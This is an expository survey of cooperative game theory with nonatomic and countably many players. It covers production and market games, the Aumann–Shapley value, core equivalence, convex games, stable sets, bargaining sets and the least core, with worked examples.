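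Often doubling the goods does not double utility. Suppose there is one good, one unit of it in total, and a population of size 1 in which everyone gets utility √x from an amount x. Let μ₁(S) be the number of people in S and μ₂(S) the amount of the good they own. Equal division is best, so

v(S) = μ₁(S)·√(μ₂(S)/μ₁(S)) = √(μ₁(S)μ₂(S)),

which is the game we solved above. The number of people acts as a second input, because the same amount of the good gives more total utility when more people share it. In the core outcome, a trader who owns the good at rate w gets 1/2 + w/2. We can check this with prices. Each trader consumes one unit, which gives utility 1, and buys the missing 1 − w at the price 1/2, which leaves 1 − (1 − w)/2 = 1/2 + w/2. (If w is greater than 1, the trader sells the difference.)

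The same method works with any finite number of types, where the traders of type i have the same concave utility function uᵢ. A coalition with yᵢ people of each type i and a bundle z of goods can earn

f(y, z) = max { Σ yᵢuᵢ(xᵢ) : Σ yᵢxᵢ ≤ z },

where xᵢ is the bundle that each person of type i consumes. If we double both the people and the goods, we can double f by repeating the same plan, so the core is nonempty. Each core outcome consists of a price for every good and, as Hart and Neyman describe it, a price for every type. Einy and colleagues require traders of the same type to have equal endowments, whereas Hart and Neyman let endowments differ within a type.

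In all these markets, f is homogeneous everywhere and not just along the diagonal. For continuous concave f, Einy and colleagues prove that this is exactly the condition for every subgame to have a nonempty core. (The subgame of S is the game that remains if only members of S can play.) They give an example where the conditions differ:

f(x, y) = √(xy)·(1 − ε(x − y)²), with 0 < ε < 10⁻⁷,

where the two inputs belong to different people and total 1 each. The extra factor equals 1 on the diagonal, so (μ₁ + μ₂)/2 is still in the core. But consider a coalition S that owns all of the first input and a quarter of the second. It earns (1/2)(1 − 9ε/16), whereas two equal halves of it earn (1/2)(1 − 9ε/64) in total. This is slightly more, so the subgame of S has an empty core.

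### Infinitely many measures

If every trader can have a different utility function, a finite list of totals may not determine a coalition's worth. *Vector Measure Games Based on Measures with Values in an Infinite Dimensional Vector Space* (Milchtaich, 1998) therefore allows μ(S) to be a point in an infinite-dimensional space. For instance, μ(S) can be the indicator function χ_S as an element of L₁. Since χ_S determines S up to a null set, this covers every game in which changing a coalition by a null set of a fixed atomless measure doesn't change its worth.

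Lyapunov's theorem no longer applies. As we saw in the first section, no coalition contains exactly half of every interval, so we can only approximate the ideal coalition h = 1/2. Divide [0, 1] into 2ᵏ equal intervals and let Sₖ contain every other one. As k grows, the share Sₖ owns of any input that has a density approaches half, although the L₁ distance between its indicator function and h is always 1/2. To extend the game to h, we therefore need f to be continuous under this weaker convergence, which only requires integrals against fixed bounded functions to converge. Milchtaich uses such extensions to calculate values rather than cores.

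Amarante, Maccheroni and colleagues (2005) prove in *Cores of non-atomic market games* that a game's core is norm compact if its extension to ideal coalitions is concave and continuous in this weak sense. Every sequence of core outcomes then has a subsequence along which the payments to all coalitions converge uniformly. This can fail without concavity. The club game's extension is continuous in the weak sense but not concave, and its core contains, for each k, the outcome with density 3/2 on Sₖ and 1/2 elsewhere. For any two values of k, some coalition receives 1/4 more under one outcome than under the other, so no subsequence of these outcomes converges uniformly.

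## Market games and cores that contain a single payoff

The exchange economies of the previous section had finitely many types of trader. If all players may differ, we can define a coalition's worth directly as the most it can produce by reallocating what its members own:

v(S) = max { ∫_S u(x(s), s) dμ(s) : ∫_S x dμ = ∫_S a dμ }.

Games of this form are market games. Aumann and Shapley interpret them as models of production. Player s owns raw material at rate a(s) and can turn an amount x into u(x, s) of finished goods. The members of S may redistribute their raw material according to any plan x that uses exactly what they own, and their total output is then the integral of u. In an exchange economy, u is utility measured in money, and x and a may be bundles of several goods.

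The maximum need not exist. Suppose the players are the points of [0, 1], u(x, s) = sx, and everybody owns 1. Giving everything to players closer and closer to 1 brings output as close to 1 as we like, but no allocation reaches it. Aumann and Shapley state that the maximum exists if u is nonnegative, bounded, measurable in both variables together, and nondecreasing and differentiable in x.

Market games are superadditive, since disjoint coalitions can carry out their separate plans side by side. They are also homogeneous of degree one, meaning that v̄(ch) = c·v̄(h) for every ideal coalition h and 0 ≤ c ≤ 1. The natural worth of h is

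v̄(h) = max { ∫ u(x(s), s)h(s) dμ(s) : ∫ xh dμ = ∫ ah dμ }.

Replacing h by ch multiplies both sides of the constraint by c, so the same plans remain feasible and each plan yields c times as much. For example, if c = 1/2, half of the producers of every kind, with half of the raw material, can each do what they did before and together make half of the output.

These results do not require diminishing returns. Suppose each player makes x² from an amount x up to 1, and 1 from any larger amount. If a coalition has half a unit per member, equal division yields 1/4 per member, but giving a full unit to half of the members yields an average of 1/2. A coalition does best by giving full units to as many members as it can, so it earns the smaller of its size and its stock of raw material, as in a glove market.

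### The Aumann–Shapley value

Shapley's value for finite games pays each player her average marginal contribution, which is the amount she adds to the group's worth when she arrives, averaged over all orders of arrival. Suppose one player owns a left glove, two others own a right glove each, and a matched pair is worth 1. The owner of the left glove adds 1 unless she arrives first, so she gets 2/3. Each owner of a right glove adds 1 only when she arrives second, after the owner of the left glove, so she gets 1/6. The only core outcome gives everything to the owner of the left glove, so in this small market the value is not in the core.

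With a continuum of players, the order of arrival matters much less. To see why, Neyman cuts T into small blocks that arrive at independent random times, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For any measure ν, the blocks that have arrived by time t have expected measure tν(T). The variance is t(1 − t) times the sum of the squares ν(B)² over all blocks B, and it tends to 0 as the blocks shrink. The arrivals are then almost a perfect sample, with a fraction t of every kind of player and every input. Averaging marginal contributions over t gives

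φ(S) = ∫₀¹ [d/dτ v̄(tχ_T + τχ_S) at τ = 0] dt.

If v = f(μ₁, …, μₙ), this becomes the diagonal formula

φ(S) = Σᵢ μᵢ(S) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(tμ₁(T), …, tμₙ(T)) dt,

which uses only derivatives on the diagonal. In the club game, f(x) = x² and ∫₀¹ 2t dt = 1, so the value is μ, or equal payment. In a continuum glove market with one unit of left gloves and two of right gloves, every perfect sample is short of left gloves. An extra left glove adds 1 and an extra right glove adds 0. The value therefore gives everything to the owners of left gloves, as the core does.

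Aumann and Shapley defined the value on a space of games called pNA. It contains all linear combinations of powers, such as μ² and μ³, of nonatomic probability measures, and every game that these combinations approximate in variation. Approximation in variation means that the total change in the error along every increasing chain of coalitions can be made arbitrarily small. If f is continuously differentiable, f(μ₁, …, μₙ) belongs to pNA. The quota game with q < 1 is not in pNA because it has a jump.

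Four requirements determine the value on pNA. It must be linear in the game, not depend on the players' names, distribute v(T), and give nobody a negative payoff when worth never falls as coalitions grow. Rearranging the players in a way that preserves μ leaves the game μᵏ unchanged, so its value must be a multiple of μ. The total is 1, so the value is μ itself. Linearity then fixes the value of sums, and continuity, which follows from the requirements, fixes it for the rest of pNA.

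### Why the core contains only the value

Aumann and Shapley prove in Theorem F that if a game in pNA is superadditive and homogeneous of degree one, its value is the only outcome in its core.

Homogeneity simplifies the formula for the value. Multiplying t and τ by the same factor multiplies the change in v̄ by that factor, so the derivative is the same for every t between 0 and 1. It therefore equals φ(S), and we can work with a single t. Aumann and Shapley also extend superadditivity to ideal coalitions, using Lyapunov's theorem to approximate them by disjoint ordinary coalitions.

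To show that the value is in the core, take 0 < t < 1 and a small τ > 0. Then

v(S) = v̄(τχ_S)/τ ≤ [v̄(tχ_T + τχ_S) − v̄(tχ_T)]/τ.

The equality follows from homogeneity and the inequality from superadditivity. As τ tends to 0, the right-hand side tends to φ(S), so φ(S) ≥ v(S). A small copy of S that joins a sample adds at least what it can earn alone, because it could always work separately.

Now let λ be any core outcome. Games in pNA satisfy the continuity condition under which every core outcome is an atomless measure, so we can extend λ to ideal coalitions by integration. There it still satisfies λ(h) ≥ v̄(h), and on the diagonal the two are equal, because λ(tχ_T) = t·v(T) = v̄(tχ_T). Hence

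λ(S) = [λ(tχ_T + τχ_S) − λ(tχ_T)]/τ ≥ [v̄(tχ_T + τχ_S) − v̄(tχ_T)]/τ.

Letting τ tend to 0 gives λ(S) ≥ φ(S). The same holds for T∖S, and both outcomes have total v(T), so λ = φ.

As an example, let v = −√(μ₁² + μ₂²), where each measure has total 1. We can think of √(μ₁² + μ₂²) as the cost of serving a coalition. The game is superadditive by the triangle inequality. The square root is not differentiable at the origin, but Milchtaich shows that for a monotonic game continuity is enough there, so the cost game is in pNA and so is v. At every other point of the diagonal both partial derivatives of −√(x² + y²) are −1/√2, so the only core outcome is

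λ = −(μ₁ + μ₂)/√2.

Its total is −√2 = v(T), and no coalition pays more than its own cost, because x + y ≤ √2·√(x² + y²). Now suppose the two measures belong to different people, and charge 0.8 per unit of the first and √2 − 0.8 ≈ 0.614 per unit of the second. A coalition with all of the first and 0.9 of the second would pay about 1.353, but serving it alone costs √1.81 ≈ 1.345, so this division is not in the core.

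### The single payoff as a market outcome

For market games, the single core payoff has an interpretation in terms of prices. Milchtaich gives a new proof of Aumann and Shapley's result that a market game is in pNA under the following conditions. Every trader starts with some of every good, and utilities are continuous, strictly increasing and differentiable with continuous partial derivatives (except possibly where the amount of a good is zero). They also grow more slowly than in proportion to consumption when consumption is large. Coalition S then receives

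∫_S [u(x(s), s) − p·(x(s) − a(s))] dμ(s),

where p is the unique vector of competitive prices and x(s) is what trader s chooses at those prices. Each trader gets the utility of what she consumes, minus the cost of what she buys and plus the revenue from what she sells.

Komiya reproduces an example of Aumann and Shapley's with one good and traders spread evenly over [0, 1]. Everyone owns 1/32, and

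u(x, s) = √(x + s) − √s.

At price 1, a trader buys until the marginal utility 1/(2√(x + s)) falls to 1. Traders with s < 1/4 therefore consume 1/4 − s and the others consume nothing. Total consumption is ∫₀^{1/4} (1/4 − s) ds = 1/32, which equals the supply, so 1 is the competitive price. The only payoff in the core is the competitive one, with density (1/2 − √s)² + 1/32 for s ≤ 1/4 and 1/32 for the other traders, who sell their endowments.

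### When the worth function has a kink

Without differentiability, the second half of the proof fails. Homogeneity and superadditivity make v̄ concave, so the one-sided derivative for τ > 0 still exists, and every core outcome gives each coalition at least the value of this derivative. But the derivative may not be additive. In the glove market with one unit of each kind, the derivative is min(μ₁(S), μ₂(S)), and every mixture of μ₁ and μ₂ is in the core.

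A kink can give the core more than one payoff only if it lies along the diagonal. Among nonnegative, superadditive, homogeneous games that can be approximated uniformly by polynomials in nonatomic measures, Neyman reports that the games with a single core outcome are exactly those in a space called pNAD. This space extends pNA by adding games that are zero on all coalitions close to a perfect sample of the players. It contains the glove market with surplus right gloves but not the one with equal amounts of left and right gloves.

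Hart (1977), in *Asymptotic Value of Games with a Continuum of Players*, studied the value at such kinks. The asymptotic value is the limit of the Shapley values of the finite games we get by cutting T into ever smaller blocks, provided that all ways of cutting lead to the same limit. Hart proved that the asymptotic value, if it exists, is the centre of symmetry of the core, meaning an outcome c such that, for every λ in the core, the mirror image 2c − λ is also in the core. In the glove market with equal amounts, it is (μ₁ + μ₂)/2, so each side gets half.

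Sampling errors explain this even split. A large random sample of the population contains nearly equal amounts of the two gloves, but it is usually slightly short of one kind. An extra glove adds 1 if it is of the scarce kind and nothing otherwise. Each kind is scarce half the time, however we divide up its owners.

Suppose that production needs three goods in equal amounts, and that there is one unit of each good, with different owners for each. The core is a triangle with corners μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃. A triangle has no centre of symmetry, so there is no asymptotic value. If we cut all the owners into similar blocks, each good is the scarcest in a random sample of blocks a third of the time. If we cut the owners of the first good into much smaller blocks, the sample contains almost exactly its expected share of that good. The first good is then the scarcest only when the other two both exceed their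 expected shares, which happens a quarter of the time.

Hart's *Measure-Based Values of Market Games* restored the existence of a value for many such games by tying it to the population measure, so that the blocks must contain nearly equal numbers of people. In Neyman's statement of the result, when the core has finite dimension, the value is an average of the core's extreme points, with weights from a normal distribution that describes the sampling errors. In the three-good example, suppose half of the population owns the first good and a quarter owns each of the other two, with equal holdings within each group. The formula then gives the owners of the first good about 30% of the output and each of the other groups about 35%. The first good has more owners, so its amount in a sample varies less and it is less often the scarcest.

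Hart (1994), in *Value Equivalence Theorems*, explains informally why the value lies in the core even when the worth function has kinks. For each random sample, the players' marginal contributions come from a plane that touches the graph of the worth function from above. Each such plane corresponds to a core outcome. The value is the average of these outcomes, so it is also in the core because the core is convex.

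### Markets without side payments

Theorem F concerns players who can transfer utility, whereas Aumann's 1964 theorem concerns traders who can exchange only goods. Trader s starts with a bundle a(s) and has preferences over bundles. A coalition S blocks an allocation x if its members can redistribute their own endowments so that each member s prefers her new bundle y(s) to x(s). An allocation is competitive if, at some prices p, almost every trader can afford her bundle and prefers no other affordable bundle. Aumann proved that the core is exactly the set of competitive allocations.

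He assumed that every good is present in the market, that traders always want more of every good, and that preferences are continuous and measurable. The preferences need not be convex, or even complete or transitive.

One direction is that every competitive allocation is in the core. If x is competitive and a coalition S blocks it with y, then almost every member's new bundle must cost more than her endowment, since otherwise she could have bought it. In total, then, the new bundles cost more than the endowments. But S only redistributed its endowments, so the two totals must be equal, which is a contradiction.

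For the converse, Aumann starts with a core allocation x and considers each trader's preferred net trades, which are the differences between the bundles she prefers to her bundle in x and her endowment. He first removes every trader who prefers some net trade with rational coordinates that almost nobody else prefers. There are only countably many rational trades, so the removed traders form a null set. Suppose some weighted average of the remaining traders' preferred net trades is negative in every good. By continuity, we can replace these trades with nearby rational ones that the same traders still prefer, while keeping the average negative. Each trade in the average is then preferred by a group of positive measure.

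The average still leaves a surplus of every good. Aumann gives a large multiple of this surplus to one more small group, whose members then also prefer their new bundles, and adjusts the weights so that the trades sum to zero. Small disjoint groups with sizes proportional to these weights can carry out the trades among themselves and block x, which contradicts the assumption that x is in the core. So some hyperplane through zero has all the preferred net trades on one side, and its normal vector is the price vector p. At these prices, no trader can get a preferred bundle for less than her endowment is worth. Aumann then uses the assumptions on preferences to show that all prices are positive and that preferred bundles cost strictly more than the endowment.

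In both theorems the core contains only outcomes that market prices can support, and atomlessness allows coalitions to include the right proportion of every kind of player. But Aumann's theorem does not make the core a single point, because a market without side payments can have several competitive equilibria, and its core contains all of them. His theorem also does not require differentiability.

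The value also has a counterpart without side payments. Shapley's version puts weights on the players' utilities and computes the value as if the weighted utilities were transferable. An allocation that achieves the resulting payoffs without transfers is called a value allocation. Aumann (1975), in *Values of Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, showed that the value allocations of a continuum market are the same as its competitive allocations. Hart explains in his 1994 survey that this equivalence relies on differentiability. Hart (1977), in *Values of Non-Differentiable Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, dropped that assumption and proved that every value allocation is still competitive, though a competitive allocation need not be a value allocation.

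### Concave utility on general player spaces

In *A Market Game with Infinitely Many Players*, Komiya (2002) allows any finite measure space of traders, so some traders may have positive weight, but he assumes that utility functions are concave. They must also be continuous, nondecreasing, and zero at zero consumption, and share a common bound for bundles of length at most 1. He proves that the core is nonempty and that every core outcome has a density.

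To prove that the core is nonempty, suppose coalitions S₁, …, Sₖ have weights w₁, …, wₖ such that the weights of the coalitions containing any given trader sum to at most 1. Let xᵢ be a nearly optimal plan for Sᵢ, and suppose each trader s receives the bundle Σ wᵢxᵢ(s), summed over the coalitions that contain her. By concavity, her utility is at least Σ wᵢu(xᵢ(s), s). The new plan uses no more than the total endowment, so the grand coalition can earn at least Σ wᵢv(Sᵢ), up to an arbitrarily small error. The game is therefore balanced. Komiya also shows that v is continuous at T, and null sets add nothing to a coalition's worth, so the earlier theorems on densities apply.

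Komiya defines a coalition's worth as a supremum, so even the only core outcome may be unattainable. Suppose u(x, s) = sx and each player has one unit of the good. Then v(T) = 1, and a coalition with members arbitrarily close to 1 is worth its size. Any coalition S can add a tiny group of players near 1, so a core outcome must give S at least its size, μ(S). Since the total is 1, the only core outcome pays everyone equally, but no allocation yields a total utility of 1.

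The market with u(x, s) = √(x + s) − √s shows that market games need not be exact. The traders in [1/2, 1] receive 1/64 in the only core outcome, but they could produce at most 1/(64√2) on their own. Komiya's theorem therefore does not follow from Schmeidler's results on exact games.

In 1969 Shapley and Martin Shubik showed that every totally balanced finite game, meaning one in which every subgame has a nonempty core, comes from a market with concave utilities. Komiya asked whether the same is true of infinite games that are continuous at T. The club game is a counterexample for atomless markets. It is continuous at T, and it is totally balanced because equal division is in the core of every subgame. Suppose it came from an atomless market, and take a nearly optimal plan for the whole population. By Lyapunov's theorem, some coalition has half of the population, the endowment, the planned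 consumption and the resulting utility. This coalition can carry out its part of the plan alone, so its worth must be at least nearly 1/2, but in the club game half of the population earns only 1/4.

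## Convex games, stable sets and bargaining sets

In production games with concave f, core payoffs come from input prices, which keeps the core small. The club game, v(S) = μ(S)², has increasing returns instead, and its core is much larger. It is an example of a convex game, meaning that

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for all coalitions A and B.

Equivalently, a group C adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one. If A ⊆ B and C is disjoint from B, then

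v(A ∪ C) − v(A) ≤ v(B ∪ C) − v(B).

This follows from applying the definition to A ∪ C and B, whose union is B ∪ C and whose intersection is A. In the club game, a group of size c that joins b people adds (b + c)² − b² = 2bc + c², which grows with b. The same is true of v = f(μ) for any convex f. Glove markets are usually not convex, because an extra right glove is worth 1 to a coalition with a spare left glove but nothing once others have brought enough right gloves. *Core Equivalence Theorems for Infinite Convex Games* (Einy, Holzman et al., 1997) mentions a producer with decreasing costs and its potential customers as an economic example of a convex game.

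### Payoffs from orderings

Suppose the players in [0, 1] join the club in order from 0 to 1, and each receives what she adds. Once [0, s] have joined, the club is worth s², and the next small group of size ds adds about 2s ds. This gives the density 2t, which we already know is in the core because the players in [0, s], the lowest-paid group of size s, receive exactly their worth, s². The reverse order gives the density 2(1 − t), and the average of the two densities is equal payment.

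In a finite convex game, for any ordering of the players, giving each player what she adds to those ahead of her produces a core outcome. A member of a coalition S adds at least as much to everyone ahead of her as she would add to only the members of S ahead of her. Summing over the members of S shows that together they receive at least v(S).

With a continuum of players, we can replace orderings by chains, which are families of coalitions such that, of any two, one contains the other. Marinacci and Montrucchio prove that in a bounded convex game, every chain has an extreme point of the core that pays each coalition in the chain exactly its worth. Conversely, if this is possible for every pair of nested coalitions, the game is convex. To see this, choose λ in the core so that it pays A ∩ B and A ∪ B exactly their worths. Then

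v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) = λ(A ∪ B) + λ(A ∩ B) = λ(A) + λ(B) ≥ v(A) + v(B).

Exact games need to have this property only for single coalitions, so not all of them are convex.

A density with total 1 is in the core of the club game exactly when, for every s, the poorest fraction s of players receives at least s² in total. Carlier and Dana (2003), in *Core of convex distortions of a probability*, describe the core of f(μ) in this way for any differentiable convex f, and show that its extreme points are the densities with the same distribution as the derivative f′. In the club game f′(x) = 2x, so at an extreme point the payment rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. One such density is 2t. Another is 4t on [0, 1/2] and 4(1 − t) on [1/2, 1], which corresponds to players joining from both ends towards the middle.

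With several inputs, convexity of f is no longer the right condition. The function (x − y)² is convex, but if different people own the two inputs, with one unit of each, the two groups earn 1 each apart and 0 together. What we need is that f be ultramodular:

f(x + h) − f(x) ≤ f(y + h) − f(y) whenever x ≤ y and h ≥ 0.

*Representation of the core of convex measure games via Kantorovich potentials* (2006) proves that if f is continuous and ultramodular, as f(x, y) = xy is, the core is the closed convex hull of the densities that come from orderings of the players. In each of these densities, a player receives the marginal products of her inputs at the moment she joins.

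The game v = μ₁μ₂ again has one unit of each input, and the two inputs have different owners. If all owners of the first input join first, they add nothing, and the owners of the second input get everything. If the two groups join at the same pace, each owner is paid, per unit of input, the fraction of her group's input already present when she joins. Two owners with the same amount of the same input can then be paid differently, which is impossible with input prices.

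Shapley's 1971 description of the core of a finite convex game also uses orderings. *A characterization of the core of convex games through Gateaux derivatives* (Marinacci and Montrucchio, 2004) extends that description to infinite games by differentiating the game's Choquet integral.

### Compactness

A continuous convex game is exact, so its core densities form a weakly compact set. This set need not be norm compact, as we saw in the club game with densities that alternate between 1/2 and 3/2 on ever shorter intervals. *On the non-compactness of the core of nonatomic convex σ-continuous measure games* (Huang, 1996) treats this lack of norm compactness for a wider class of convex games.

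Let μ be length on [0, 1] and let f be continuous and convex. The core of f(μ) is norm compact only when f is linear, in which case it contains a single outcome. To see why, suppose f is not linear. Then an ordering gives a core density g that is not constant. Define g_k(t) = g(2ᵏt), keeping only the fractional part of 2ᵏt, so that g_k repeats the pattern of g 2ᵏ times. Each g_k has the same distribution as g, so it is also in the core. But when k is much larger than j, g_j and g_k behave almost like independent random variables, so the L₁ distance between them does not tend to 0 and no subsequence converges in norm.

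### Stable sets

If an outcome is outside the core, some coalition can improve on it, but the improvement may itself be open to objections. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable sets address this problem.

Einy, Holzman and their co-authors define them for nonnegative superadditive games on a σ-algebra of coalitions. Let σ(S) be the infimum of v(S₁) + v(S₂) + … over all divisions of S into countably many coalitions. This is what the members of S can count on without cooperating. In the club game, dividing S into n equal parts gives a total of μ(S)²/n, so σ(S) = 0. The outcomes are the nonnegative charges ξ with ξ(T) ≤ v(T) and ξ(S) ≥ σ(S) for every S.

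A coalition A is inessential if v(A) = σ(A) and v(A ∪ B) = v(A) + v(B) for every B disjoint from A, so that its members gain nothing by cooperating with each other or with outsiders. All other coalitions are essential. An outcome λ dominates ξ if some essential coalition A satisfies

λ(A) ≤ v(A), and λ(B) > ξ(B) for every essential B ⊆ A.

In the club game, the essential coalitions are those of positive measure. For outcomes with densities, λ therefore dominates ξ if some coalition of positive measure can obtain on its own the total that λ assigns to it, and almost every member prefers λ to ξ.

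A set of outcomes is stable if it has two properties:

- *Internal stability:* no outcome in the set dominates another.
- *External stability:* every outcome outside the set is dominated by one in the set.

No outcome dominates a core outcome ξ, since an outcome λ that dominated ξ through a coalition A would satisfy ξ(A) < λ(A) ≤ v(A), but ξ(A) ≥ v(A) in the core. The core is therefore internally stable, and every stable set contains it. If the core is also externally stable, it is the only stable set, because any outcome added to it would be dominated by a core outcome.

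The core can fail to be externally stable. In a glove market with one unit of left gloves, two units of right gloves and different owners for each kind, the only core outcome gives everything to the owners of left gloves. This outcome does not dominate an equal division of the output between the two sides, because only the owners of left gloves prefer it, and they can earn nothing without the owners of right gloves.

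Einy and colleagues prove that the core of a continuous convex game is its unique stable set. Continuity at T is enough, since a convex game that is continuous at T is continuous at every coalition. Shapley had proved the result for finite games, but the known proofs did not seem to extend to a general space of players.

### The main argument

Let ξ be a measure with ξ(S) < v(S) for some S. The proof shows that some coalition A maximizes the shortfall v(A) − ξ(A), and that some core outcome λ gives A exactly v(A) and every part of A at least as much as ξ does.

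For example, let ξ have density 3t² in the club game. The poorest fraction s of the players receives s³ but can earn s², and the difference is largest at s = 2/3. So A = [0, 2/3], which is worth 4/9 but receives 8/27. The core outcome with density 2t gives A exactly 4/9, and 2t is greater than 3t² for 0 < t < 2/3, so this outcome dominates ξ.

In general, we first have to show that the largest shortfall exists. Suppose that ξ has a density with respect to a measure ν whose null sets are exactly the null coalitions of v. Einy and colleagues extend v to ideal coalitions h by the Choquet integral

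v̂(h) = ∫₀¹ v({t : h(t) ≥ x}) dx.

In the production games, v̂(h) differs from the natural worth v̄(h). If everyone in the club game takes part half-time, v̂(h) is 1/2 but v̄(h) is 1/4. Because the game is convex, v̂(h) is the smallest payment to h in the core. The set of ideal coalitions is weakly compact and v̂ − ξ is upper semicontinuous on it, so v̂ − ξ attains its maximum at some h. This maximum is the average of v − ξ over the coalitions {t : h(t) ≥ x}. Since v − ξ cannot exceed the maximum on any of these coalitions, it must equal the maximum on at least one, which we can take as A.

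Now let B be any part of A. By the result on chains, some core outcome λ pays both A∖B and A exactly their worths. Because A has the largest shortfall,

λ(B) = v(A) − v(A∖B) ≥ ξ(A) − ξ(A∖B) = ξ(B).

So far λ may depend on B. The same argument works for ideal coalitions contained in A, and a minimax theorem then gives a single λ for all of them.

Domination requires strict inequalities, so Einy and colleagues apply this result to ξ + εν for a small ε > 0. Every essential part of A has positive ν-measure and so receives strictly more than under ξ. They treat measures without a density by separating off the part that is singular with respect to ν.

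If ξ is not countably additive, it is the sum of a measure and a charge that vanishes on every coalition in an increasing sequence C₁ ⊆ C₂ ⊆ … whose union includes almost everyone. By continuity, if S gets less than its worth under ξ, so does S ∩ Cₙ for large n. We can then apply the argument to the subgame on S ∩ Cₙ. In a convex game, every core outcome of a subgame extends to a core outcome of the whole game, which completes the proof.

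Without continuity, a convex game may have no stable set. An example is Kannai's game, in which a coalition of the players 1, 2, 3, … earns 1 if it leaves out only finitely many players and 0 otherwise. A related result for finite games is that a payoff is in the core exactly when no core payoff of a subgame dominates it. According to *Stability of the core mapping in games with a countable set of players* (1997), this can fail with countably many players, even in convex games, but it holds under a mild continuity condition.

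A game can have a stable core without being convex. Einy, Holzman and colleagues (1996) prove in *Core and stable sets of large games arising in economics* that the core is stable in nonatomic glove markets with equal totals of every good. Marinacci and Montrucchio (2003) show in *Cores and stable sets of finite dimensional games* that the core is the unique stable set of every exact game whose core is finite-dimensional and consists of nonatomic measures.

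### The Mas-Colell bargaining set

In a bargaining set, an objection counts only if no other coalition has a good enough reply. In the original version, by Aumann and Michael Maschler, one player objects against another, which makes little sense when single players have no weight. In 1989 Andreu Mas-Colell proposed a version in which coalitions make the objections, and proved that in an atomless exchange economy it gives exactly the competitive allocations.

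Einy and colleagues extend his definition to games on a measurable space of players. Let ξ be a bounded charge with ξ(T) ≤ v(T). An objection to ξ is a coalition A with a charge η such that

- η(A) ≤ v(A) and η(A) > ξ(A), and
- η(B) ≥ ξ(B) for every B ⊆ A.

So A can afford η, no part of A loses, and A as a whole gains. A counter-objection is a coalition C with a charge ζ such that

- ζ(C) ≤ v(C),
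- ζ(B) ≥ η(B) for every B ⊆ A ∩ C, and ζ(D) ≥ ξ(D) for every D ⊆ C∖A, and
- ζ(C) > η(A ∩ C) + ξ(C∖A).

In a counter-objection by a coalition C, members of C who took part in the objection must get at least what the objection offered them, the other members must get at least what they had, and C as a whole must gain. An objection is justified if it has no counter-objection, and the bargaining set contains every outcome ξ without a justified objection. Core outcomes face no objections, so they all belong to the bargaining set.

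A coalition C has a counter-objection exactly when v(C) > η(A ∩ C) + ξ(C∖A). For example, suppose the proposed density in the club game is again 3t², and [0, 1/2] objects with density 2t. Under this objection, [0, 2/3] would receive 1/4 + (8/27 − 1/8) ≈ 0.421, but it can earn 4/9 ≈ 0.444, so it has a counter-objection. If [0, 2/3] itself objects with density 2t, the other players keep 3t², which exceeds 2t for t > 2/3. Every coalition then gets at least its worth, so the objection is justified.

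For continuous convex games, Einy and colleagues prove that the core is exactly the set of countably additive measures in the bargaining set. Let ξ be a measure outside the core, and take A and λ from the main argument. Write d(S) = v(S) − ξ(S) for the shortfall of S. By convexity, for every coalition C,

d(C) ≤ d(A ∪ C) + d(A ∩ C) − d(A) ≤ d(A ∩ C) ≤ λ(A ∩ C) − ξ(A ∩ C).

The second inequality holds because A has the largest shortfall, and the third because λ is in the core. Adding ξ(C) gives v(C) ≤ λ(A ∩ C) + ξ(C∖A), so C has no counterobjection. The objection is justified, so ξ is not in the bargaining set.

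The bargaining set can also contain charges that are not measures. Einy and colleagues give an example with countably many players, but the idea also works on [0, 1]. Let v = μ, so that μ is the only core outcome, and let θ be the charge from the unanimity game, which assigns 1 to the set of all players but 0 to null sets and to [ε, 1] for every ε > 0. A coalition that objects to θ must leave out a positive measure of players, since otherwise θ would already give it 1. For some ε > 0, the outsiders in [ε, 1] have positive measure. They get nothing under θ but can earn their own measure, so they have a counter-objection. Every objection to θ therefore fails, and θ is in the bargaining set.

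Without continuity, even a measure in the bargaining set can be outside the core. In Kannai's game, let player i receive 2⁻ⁱ. The coalition of everyone except player 1 receives 1/2 but can earn 1, so this outcome is not in the core. Any coalition A that objects must leave out only finitely many players and give each member a positive amount. If A drops one member, the others can still earn 1 and divide that member's share among themselves, so every objection has a counter-objection.

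### The least core and kernel with countably many players

When the core is empty, we can look for outcomes that leave coalitions with the smallest possible grievance. Einy, Monderer and Moreno (1998), in *The least core, kernel and bargaining sets of large games*, study this for players 1, 2, 3, … when every set of players is a coalition. The least core consists of the individually rational outcomes λ with λ(T) = v(T) that minimise

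sup { v(S) − λ(S) : S a coalition }.

If the core is nonempty, the minimum is 0 and the least core equals the core. In the three-player game where any two players, or all three together, can earn 1, the least core contains only the equal split, which gives each pair 1/3 less than it can earn on its own.

The least core of a continuous superadditive game is a nonempty, norm-compact set of measures. To see why it contains only measures, suppose that an element λ of the least core had a part that gave nothing to any finite group. By continuity, a coalition's first n members have almost the same worth as the whole coalition when n is large, and they receive nothing from this part. We could therefore redistribute it in proportion to the rest of λ without increasing the largest shortfall. Coalitions that still received nothing might have the same shortfall as before. But a small transfer to their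 members from a player who receives something would then reduce the largest shortfall, which contradicts the choice of λ.

The kernel compares players in pairs. Let

s_ij(λ) = sup { v(S) − λ(S) : S contains i but not j },

which measures how much i could hope to gain without j. An outcome is in the prekernel if s_ij(λ) = s_ji(λ) for every pair. The kernel allows s_ij(λ) > s_ji(λ) if j already gets no more than she could earn alone. Einy and colleagues show that in a continuous superadditive game the prekernel and the least core have an outcome in common. They solve the game for the first n players, where finite theory provides such an outcome, and then take a limit.

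Every measure in the prekernel belongs to both the Aumann–Maschler and the Mas-Colell bargaining sets. Suppose j objects to i through a coalition A. Since the measure is in the prekernel, some coalition B containing i but not j has at least as large a shortfall as A. Player j takes part of A's gain, so B can match what A offered their common members and still have something left. Both bargaining sets are therefore nonempty even when the core is empty.

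A 1971 theorem by Eugene Wesley shows that the kernel is nonempty if the players' largest possible contributions have a finite sum and another condition holds. The 1998 theorem does not require the sum to be finite. In one of its examples, player i has weight c/i², where c makes the total weight 1, and a coalition with total weight x earns 1 − √(1 − x). Player i can add as much as √c/i, and these amounts have an infinite sum, but the game is continuous. But Wesley's theorem also covers cases where the players are already divided into separate coalitions.

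These results do not carry over directly to a continuum. With countably many players, each can have positive weight and her own payoff λ({i}). In a nonatomic game where null sets do not affect worth, adding player i to a coalition or removing player j changes neither the coalition's worth nor its total payoff under an outcome with a density. So s_ij(λ) = s_ji(λ) for every pair, and the prekernel contains every such outcome with total v(T).

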